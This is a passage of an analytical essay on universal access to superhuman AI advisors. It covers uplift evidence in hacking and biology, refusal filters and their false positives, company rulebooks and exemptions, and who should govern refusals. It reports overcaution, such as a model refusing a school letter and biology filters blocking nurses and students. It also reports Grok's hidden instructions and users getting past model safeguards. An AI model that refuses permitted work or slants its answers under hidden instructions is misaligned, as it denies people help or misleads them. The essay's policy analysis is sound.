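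If the same hundred people used the advisor to lie in court, they could do much less harm. Each would face one opponent, who would have her own advisor and could appeal to a judge. Universal access is therefore most dangerous where a single success does very great harm and the victims have no chance to respond.

Bostrom suggests some limited precautions, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. But he argues that full protection against every such technology would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. That would be a terrible result for a scheme meant to prevent concentrated power. If an unrestricted advisor made mass killing easy, frightened citizens might accept a government with more power over them than any company or landlord has today.

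In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and points out the dangers of relying too much on governance, according to the abstract.

### Meta's case

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that defenders can keep up partly because police and armies have more computing power than criminals. He also expects wide use to make computer systems safer, as he says it did for open-source software, where more people can find and fix flaws. Restrictions would take AI tools away from the many small organisations that need them to protect themselves.

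In biology and chemistry, he expects physical materials to be easier for governments to control than the spread of knowledge. He also wants cures to be developed and approved faster. He argues that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused significant problems, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking.

Computing power, repairs and control of materials are different kinds of defence, so the argument could hold in some fields but not others.

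### Attacks on computer systems

The best evidence comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

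The AI Security Institute and its partners had spent five months building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. No model had finished the institute's much easier test, a small and weakly defended network, until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported.

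Real attacks would be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Alias Robotics, a security company, says in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that when its automated defender changed the network during an attack, attackers succeeded at most 55% of the time, and in some setups never, though the company sells such defences and is describing its own product.

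All of these tests used agents. With an advisor, a person would have to carry out each step, which takes time and some skill. But someone who can program could turn the advisor into an agent by writing a short script that runs its suggestions and sends back the results. Limiting a model to advice therefore offers protection only if the host watches for such scripts, which isn't possible when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

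The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a comparison in which two recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could arrive between March and June 2027.

More computing power would help defenders less than Zuckerberg suggests, because attackers don't need a large budget when an attack costs $168. Defenders have the advantage that they can run the same search on their own network first, for the same price, but they then have to fix the weaknesses it finds.

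### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses AI to find flaws in important software so that its owners can fix them. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list for open-source security. Of the 530 most serious flaws, 75 had a fix, according to an account of the same update on longform.social. Some volunteers who maintain the software had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

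Many of those reports were only weeks old, so a low figure in May isn't surprising. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck looked again and found that 202 flaws, 0.8% of everything the AI had found, had a confirmed fix. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software, because humans have to check each one before reporting it. These figures depend on Anthropic's own records. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier calls the data "fishy" and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details.

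Well-staffed projects are doing much better. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports him saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that wide use makes systems more secure, at least where someone is paid to fix the flaws. Elsewhere, the volume of reports can do damage. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

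A repair also protects nobody until the organisations that use the software install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which covers a yearly study of security breaches, reports that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting, so AI didn't cause the slowdown, and organisations were already this slow when the surge began.

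An example shows why slow repairs matter so much. Suppose some widely used software has 1,000 flaws. Before AI, attackers and defenders both know the same 100, and defenders repair half of them, which leaves attackers 50 to use. Then both sides get an AI advisor that finds the same 950 flaws. If defenders now repair 90% of those, 95 stay open, almost twice as many as before. They would have to repair nearly 95% to get back to 50. If each side instead finds a random 950, attackers will also know some flaws that defenders missed, and will have about 138 to use in total.

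The repairs take time as well. If half of the remaining flaws close every 43 days, the numbers fall as follows.

| Days after both sides find the flaws | Known flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 950 |
| 43 | 475 |
| 86 | 238 |
| 129 | 119 |
| 143 | 95 |

Repairs take nearly five months to reach 90%. Even then, a company whose systems had 20 of the 1,000 flaws would have an 86% chance that at least one was still open, if the repairs it has installed are random. Giving attackers and defenders equal advice has produced this result, which is why many people want to give defenders a head start.

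### Why defenders can't simply use more AI

It is difficult to have AI make the repairs too, for reasons Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gives in a post covered by *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's AI can easily check whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on systems that people are using, and a bad repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would. A human therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

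Chismon's argument about agents implies that even an agent wouldn't fully solve the small water company's problem, because somebody would still have to test each repair, schedule the downtime and take the blame if the pumps stopped. The problem is worse with old devices. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports newly discovered flaws in connected devices and links them to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

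So far, the damage has been smaller than one might expect from these numbers. By late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably, and in early November experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. AI made these attacks faster and cheaper, which hurt organisations that had neglected basic security.

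Zuckerberg could still be right about the long run, since each repaired flaw is gone for good and AI may eventually write code that is mathematically proven secure. Until then, judging by the evidence from 2026, attackers seem to gain more than all but the best-staffed defenders.

### Fraud and political manipulation

Fraud is closer to the case of the tenant and her landlord. A fraudster usually has to deceive each victim separately, and a victim with a good advisor could ask whether the message from her bank is genuine. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds that AI helps criminals produce convincing phishing messages and deepfakes, faster and on a larger scale. It also describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February. The services' refusal policies evidently didn't stop him.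 He got into devices by exploiting stolen login details, weak passwords and the lack of a second login step, so ordinary precautions would have kept him out.

Better advice could reduce this kind of crime considerably if people ask for it, but the Tennessee students rarely opened their free tutor, which suggests that many people may not ask. Someone who believes a message is from her son has no reason to consult an advisor, so protection against fraud probably has to run automatically, on her phone or at her bank.

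The best 2026 evidence of political misuse comes from the companies whose models the propagandists used. The Record reported in October that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting reprints, under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice.

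The comments were the easiest part of these campaigns to produce and apparently the least effective. The operators had more success when they borrowed the credibility of a research institute or a news site, which took planning and people as well as text. A superhuman advisor would be good at that planning, but it would also help opponents, reporters and election officials respond. OpenAI could catch these operators because it can see how people use its service, and it couldn't have done so if they had run an open model on their own machines.

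### What uplift trials in biology have found

Uplift is how much an advisor raises someone's chance of completing a task above what it would be with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers give one group AI and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare the results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI or only the internet for tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.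 Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

A trial of work done entirely on a computer had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better without the novices. About nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

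The two results are compatible because AI helped a lot when the task was to give the right answer and much less when people had to work with their hands. The students in Sierra Leone and the shop owners in Kenya also found that having good advice did not mean they could use it. This gives Zuckerberg some support because it suggests that materials and practical skill were still the main obstacles at the time of these trials.

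But the laboratory trial tested the models of mid-2025, which were far weaker than those of December 2026. A much better advisor might explain each step more clearly, notice mistakes in a photograph or find a plan that needs less skill. The trials also recruited novices. A trained biologist already has the practical skill and might lack only the advice. A small increase in the success rate among trained biologists could be more dangerous than a large one among novices.

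Controlling materials is a better defence than controlling knowledge as long as the dangerous materials are rare and few companies sell them. Bostrom's proposal for monitored DNA companies also depends on these conditions. This defence would fail if an advisor found a way to do the same harm with common materials, as in his story about household bombs. New cures might also arrive too late for the first victims of an attack. Altman proposes "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", which are defences that work against any disease. Clean indoor air and good masks would qualify, and people could have them in place before anyone identified the threat. But providing them everywhere would take years, while an advisor can reach a billion people on the day it is released.

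Biology is the strongest case for refusing some requests, even though the evidence of actual harm is much weaker than in computer security. A few thousand successful hacks would cost a lot of money, but one successful attempt to start a pandemic could kill more people than any advisor could plausibly save from eviction. Designers would still have to decide who sets the limits and how narrow they should be.

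### Moonshot's attempt to remove dangerous knowledge

A developer that releases a model's weights can't enforce refusals, since users can retrain the model to answer. It can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. According to The Next Web, Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

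Filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor had failed 67%, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking. Hacking relies heavily on programming and reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. Filtering seems to have done little harm to the model's general abilities, since Kimi still led the open models. It also hinders defenders somewhat, because they use much of the same knowledge to test their own systems.

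Filtering might work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In October, the AI Security Institute found that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models of proteins, but warned that the effect might not last if someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data). An attacker would need that data and the skill to use it. This rules out most people who would simply have asked a model for help, but probably not a government or a skilled group.

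### Whether a small disaster would come first

Scott Alexander expects open models to cause harm, but in Astral Codex Ten he gives a reason to allow them for now. He argues that societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. Political effort to prevent a danger in advance therefore makes sense only if the first clear sign would come too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI that wants to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it could win.

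Alexander argues that hacking is different. Criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, companies would face lawsuits, and governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism scarier but expects a similar sequence. Most past bioterrorists were very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the incidents he looked at is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments to panic and impose a ban at that point.

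The best counterargument, he thinks, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempted attacks between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. In that case, the first attack would already be a catastrophe. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

The time available depends on the speed of progress. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. Nobody has measured how quickly AI could make biological attacks deadlier, but there is an estimate for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks AI can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. The institute's estimate three months earlier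 was eight months. The table uses the 4.7-month rate and a faster one, and assumes that someone attempts a serious attack every two years on average.

| Time for effectiveness to double | Time from 2 times to 1,000 times | Chance of no attempt in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 3.5 years | 17% |
| 2 months | 1.5 years | 47% |

Alexander is right that a warning is more likely than not on these assumptions, but a 17% chance of no warning before a catastrophe is uncomfortably high. More frequent attempts would lower that chance, and so would good detection, since a failed plot that the police discover can also serve as a warning.

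His argument also depends on governments acting on the warning. The NCSC has reported more AI-assisted attacks, some using cheap open models, which looks like the early stage he describes. But the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were still available to download in December. Perhaps the damage was too small to frighten anyone, or perhaps people get used to attacks that grow a little every month.

A warning is also more useful when the public advisor is hosted than when its weights are open. A host could change its refusal policy within hours of a first attack. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a ban would mainly stop later models. For open weights, Alexander's argument works only if the model behind the first serious attack is weak enough for the world to live with permanently.

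## Who decides what the advisor refuses

A public advisor that answers every question will help the few people who want to kill as many others as possible, so it has to refuse some questions. But when it refuses a question that a company, an army or a police force can get answered, those institutions gain the exclusive access that the scheme was meant to end. The people who decide what the advisor refuses therefore gain a good deal of power over everyone else.

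Even a rule that seems minor can matter. Suppose the public advisor won't draft court papers, which lowers the value of its advice from 10 to 5, but the landlord's attorneys have a professional edition that will draft them. In the example with 80 and 20 units of resources, this raises the landlord's chance of winning from 80% to 89%.

The advisor also can't usually tell who is asking. In an early version of its rules, OpenAI used shoplifting as an example. The model should not give out effective shoplifting methods, but it should tell a shopkeeper which common methods to watch for. The two lists would overlap a lot, and anyone can claim to own a shop. OpenAI accepted this, and treated a thief who lies to the model as a case of human misuse, for which he might lose his account. Closing an account is an adequate response when someone uses the model's advice to shoplift, but not when someone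 uses it to start a pandemic.

### A filter that catches 99 people and blocks a million

Suppose again that 100 of the advisor's billion users intend mass harm. A filter catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Intend mass harm | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | About 1 million |
| Not blocked | 1 | About 999 million |

Only about one in 10,000 of the people the advisor refuses is dangerous, so a refusal is almost no evidence against the person refused. If a host gave all their names to the police, the police would have to find the 99 dangerous people among a million innocent ones.

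The filter can still be well worth having. In the earlier example, the advisor raised each dangerous person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which made at least one success about 63% likely. With the filter, that falls to about 2%. Avoiding a pandemic justifies the filter even if a million people each lose an hour looking for their answer elsewhere. The same filter would not be worthwhile in tenancy law, where it would only stop 99 people from abusing a court form. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, similarly says that Claude should refuse some requests even if only one asker in a million would misuse the answer, and should help with others even if most askers have bad intentions.

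These figures count each person once. If the filter checks every question separately, a harmless user who asks 1,000 questions a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. A dangerous user who tries 100 wordings, each with a 1% chance of getting past the filter, also has about a 63% chance of succeeding. The host can look for repeated attempts, but then it has to keep a record of what people ask.

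Wrongful refusals fall mostly on people who work or study close to a dangerous subject. If only 20 million users ever ask about biology, and all million errors are among them, the filter blocks 5% of that group, including nurses, students and laboratory staff. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains about how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" at a biology question, though he says it has become slightly more graceful. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg says that a leading model declined to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Such a refusal only upholds the model's stated opinion about schools, while biology filters help protect against a catastrophe.

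Altman wants OpenAI to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax its limits as evidence comes in. However, refusals produce very little evidence of what people lose as a result. The host can count the questions it declined, but it doesn't find out about the experiment nobody ran or the tenant who gave up.

### What the companies' rulebooks say

OpenAI's rulebook is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged from the previous version and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbid, among other things, using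 its models for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes".

A developer's instructions to OpenAI's model outrank a user's, so a property company could build an assistant for tenants and instruct it not to discuss withholding rent. OpenAI concedes that users may not know what a developer's instructions are. It trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, and points out that anyone can use ChatGPT directly. This is a reasonable safeguard for people who know that their app is restricted, but those who don't know may see no reason to switch.

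According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the rules for its models, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result. This is a fairly broad group, but they all work for OpenAI. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect the company's "license to operate", which includes its reputation. That goal gives OpenAI a reason to have its models refuse questions that could embarrass it, even if the answers would be useful and harmless.

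OpenAI also argues that it needs detailed rules because people disagree about values, so intelligence alone can't settle what to refuse. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would draw every boundary itself and people would have nothing to debate. Written rules also force the company to make changes openly.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution, as published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise mostly explains values and reasons. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Judgement works better in cases nobody foresaw, but a user who thinks Claude has refused wrongly has no clause to cite, which makes the refusal harder to appeal.

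Claude's constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that Claude should regard itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. Whether a bid for power is legitimate depends partly on whether it uses fair methods or relies on fraud, coercion or getting around constitutional limits; whether courts, elections and the press can still check the result; and whether it happens openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

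In his essay, Zuckerberg writes that Meta's agents will follow their users' goals within legal and safety limits, but he doesn't list those limits, so most of Meta's refusal policy is still open. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases, but deciding which questions a released model may decline is a separate job. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Yet he also calls Meta a "founder-controlled company", so the board depends on him even though it is meant to restrain him.

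A rulebook only helps if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on giving advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine. OpenAI has since reported broad improvement, and those models are long out of date. Still, a scheme meant to help people in court and in politics should test these two areas first.

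### Exemptions

Some customers can already get answers that the public can't. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved computer-security defenders. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, is open only to approved organisations and their authorised users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. These exemptions are easy to defend, since a hospital testing its own network needs information that would also help an attacker, but OpenAI alone decides who qualifies for them.

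Exemptions for governments are more worrying, because governments can also arrest people. Anthropic has said since 2024 that it grants selected agencies exceptions to its usage policy for purposes such as legally authorised foreign intelligence work. In February 2026, by Anthropic's account, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

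People who fear an AI-enabled coup may be glad that Anthropic refused. But the limits existed only because one company wrote them into its terms, and a competitor could have accepted the department's terms instead. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the army may do. A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would have bound every supplier and would not have depended on one chief executive's courage.

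The most important exception to the refusal rules may be the company that sets them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* quotes a critic who imagines a public chatbot with admirable democratic rules alongside a more powerful internal version that automates the company's research, security and lobbying and follows the company's interests. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anyone checking a refusal policy therefore needs to know which rules apply to models the public never sees.

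### What governments require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the most prominent American commitment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
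3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive called it "a start". None of the four layers gives users a reason for a refusal or a way to contest it. An auditor might well test whether a biology filter catches the 99 dangerous people, but would have no duty to count the million others.

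Other American policy mostly pushes against refusals. A federal plan promotes free speech in AI systems and revises the government's purchasing guidelines, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The administration's proposed framework for legislation would protect free speech, override state AI laws and create no new regulator, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists it as not enacted. Purchasing rules can affect the answers everyone gets if a developer prefers to train one model that the government will buy rather than maintain a separate model for the public.

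The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying 2025 code of practice names four kinds to consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. It leaves the companies to decide which questions their models refuse.

China goes furthest. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a technical standard, developers have to test that their models refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. A limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea that democracies could copy, although 5% is fifty times the error rate in the filter example. But the list of forbidden subjects protects the people who wrote it. The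 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that use AI without offering it to the public, so an institution can have an unrestricted model while citizens can't.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans write rules for a chatbot in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants proposed principles and voted on each other's through Polis, an online tool used to find statements on which opposing groups agree. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people.

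Anthropic trained one model on each set of rules. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories. So ordinary people can write rules that work, at least for general behaviour. But the practical result was small. Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution in 2024, and its own staff led the writing of the 2026 version.

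OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to try out democratic methods, and in 2025 it asked roughly 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should answer. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. OpenAI still mentions this work, which it calls collective alignment, as one source of feedback. Both companies chose the questions in their experiments and were free to ignore the answers, which makes the experiments closer to market research than to the democratic decisions Altman says he wants.

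### Comparing the possible deciders

| Decider | Legitimacy | Competence | Speed | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Weak, since nobody outside chose them | High on the model, lower on local law and politics | Hours or days | Investors, big customers, a government with contracts to offer |
| Company board | Weak, since it answers to shareholders | Depends on what staff report | Weeks | The founder or largest shareholders |
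| Legislature or regulator | Strong in a working democracy | Mixed, and reliant on company data | Months or years | The governing party, industry lobbyists |
| Courts | Strong, but limited to cases that somebody brings | High on rights, low on biology | Months or years | Hard to capture quickly, but costly to use |
| Citizens' panel | Good if a lottery picks its members | Good on values, low on technical risk | Months | Whoever picks the questions and the experts |

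Every candidate has a serious weakness, so dividing the job makes sense. A legislature could list the few subjects on which the advisor must refuse to help, such as weapons that can kill thousands of people, and cap the rate of wrongful refusals on all others. The company would build these rules into the advisor's filters and training, which nobody else can do. Citizens' panels are best suited to questions of value, such as how far the advisor may go in writing political messages, and an independent tribunal could hear complaints.

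The main problem with this division is that a parliament won't respond within a day to a new way of attacking hospitals, while a company can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the one in October. But a company could also use the power to make quick changes to silence a critic. A sensible compromise would let the company add emergency refusals on its own and have them lapse after, say, 60 days unless the regulator confirms them.

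Public control over what the advisor refuses is only as good as the government exercising it. In a country whose ruling party controls the legislature, the regulator and the courts, it may be better for a private company abroad to decide. Open weights may be better still, though they would leave the biology problem unsolved.

### Lawful advice on gaining power

The hardest requests to decide on are lawful ones from people who want more power. A candidate asks how to win a district. A mining company asks how to buy up most of the world's supply of a metal before its rivals notice. A president asks which emergency powers he can use without a court's approval. All three may be acting within the law, but any of them might use the answer to weaken the limits on their own power.

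A blanket refusal would mostly protect people who already have power, because they can pay human strategists and newcomers can't. It would also make the advisor useless for unions, opposition parties and start-ups, which the scheme is supposed to help. OpenAI's own example of a controversial but lawful request is a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without first asking for an ethical justification. The same principle would cover a lawful request from an ambitious politician.

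An advisor that answers everyone equally gives some protection, since the opposition can ask it the same question the president asked. But this helps only if opponents have time to respond, which they usually do in an election campaign but may not on the night of a coup.

Anthropic's three considerations are enough to decide easy cases, such as a plan to win by persuading voters, which passes all three, or a secret plan to cancel the election, which fails all three. A harder case is a party that wants help redrawing electoral districts in its own favour, in a state that allows this. The method is legal and the new map is public, but voters would find it harder to remove the party. If the advisor refuses, a company has taken sides in a political dispute, but if it helps, the party could become almost unbeatable. A refusal might also achieve very little, because the party could split its plan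 into twenty innocent questions about geography and past election results.

The better default is for an advisor to answer lawful questions about power, give everybody the same answers, and refuse when a plan depends on violence, fraud or preventing people from voting, suing or publishing. The current Model Spec partly supports this. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The advisor would still help with some dangerous but lawful plans, which constitutional law should stop.

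Agents need stricter limits than advisors because the "many hands" argument applies much more strongly to them. If agents can do the work of the president's officials, there may be no one left to refuse if the agents don't.

### What a fair process needs at minimum

The host should publish its rules, including those for the filters around the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that its public Model Spec might omit some details but would be consistent with how it wants its models to behave. The system people use also has monitoring and enforcement outside the model. Some technical details have to stay secret so that attackers can't design around them, but the host can publish the list of refused subjects and the rate of wrongful refusals for each.

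Users should also get a reason for each refusal. "I can't help with that" leaves a tenant unsure whether her plan is illegal, the question was too risky or the app's owner dislikes it. The advisor could name the rule and the body that made it without identifying the dangerous detail. It should be forbidden to refuse silently by giving a deliberately worse answer, because users can't contest a refusal they don't know about. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms explain why they removed a user's post and offer a way to complain.

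Reviewing appeals would take relatively few people. If all million wrongly blocked people in the filter example appealed and each case took ten minutes, about 104 full-time reviewers could handle them in a year. But the 99 dangerous people who were blocked would appeal too. If reviewers wrongly cleared 1% of them, about one more would get through, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise from about 2% to 3%. A successful appeal should therefore unlock the answer immediately in law or politics, but in the most dangerous parts of biology it should lead to a corrected rule or to access for people who have proved who they are.

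Finally, there should be a record of who has each exemption, which subjects it covers, who approved it and when it ends. For example, an army medical laboratory might be allowed to ask about certain pathogens for vaccine research until June 2028. If an entry has to be secret, a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition could see all of it while the public sees only that it exists. The record should also include the host's own unrestricted models. Every exemption should end after a fixed period unless the body that approved it renews it.

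## Who runs the advisor, and what control that gives them

Besides setting refusal rules, the host trains the model, gives it instructions that users don't see, chooses where it looks things up, keeps records of what people ask, sets the price and can close accounts. A tenant and her landlord could get equally good advice while both depending on a company that can change it overnight.

Ben Goertzel, as reported by Shimabukuro, distinguishes the balance of power among a system's users from the balance of power over the system itself. Universal access could make power among users more balanced but control of the system less so, because people who used to ask different lawyers and read different newspapers would all rely on one host.

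Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI serves while its user thinks it works only for her. They write about agents, but an advisor can have shadow principals too, since a user who follows slanted advice carries out their wishes herself. Stocker and Lehr also expect people with technical skill and their own data to escape some of this influence by building customised systems, which a landlord with several thousand flats could do but a tenant probably couldn't.

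### The host's levers

| Lever | How abuse would show | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The same slant in all answers, even with web search switched off | Outside testers who compare models, though they can rarely prove intent |
| Hidden instructions | Answers that change from one day to the next, or a subject that keeps coming up | Users, if the change is crude; otherwise testers who repeat the same questions |
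| Choice of sources | Links that lean one way or leave out one side | Anyone who counts the links |
| Advertising | Advice that favours whoever pays | Testers who compare the free and paid versions |
| Logs | Nothing in the answers, but private plans reach a landlord, a rival or the police | Staff who leak, courts, regulators with access to the host's systems |
| Price | A higher bill, or weaker answers for the same money | Users see the bill, but only tests reveal weaker answers |
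| Withdrawal | A closed account or a blocked country | Whoever loses access, at once |

### Grok's instructions and ChatGPT's flattery

The best-documented cases of hidden instructions concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, somebody changed the instructions again, and Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" modification both times, according to The Decoder (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company admitted the May change had bypassed its review process. xAI reversed the change and published Grok's instructions online.

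In July, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes how the researcher Simon Willison discovered the same month that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

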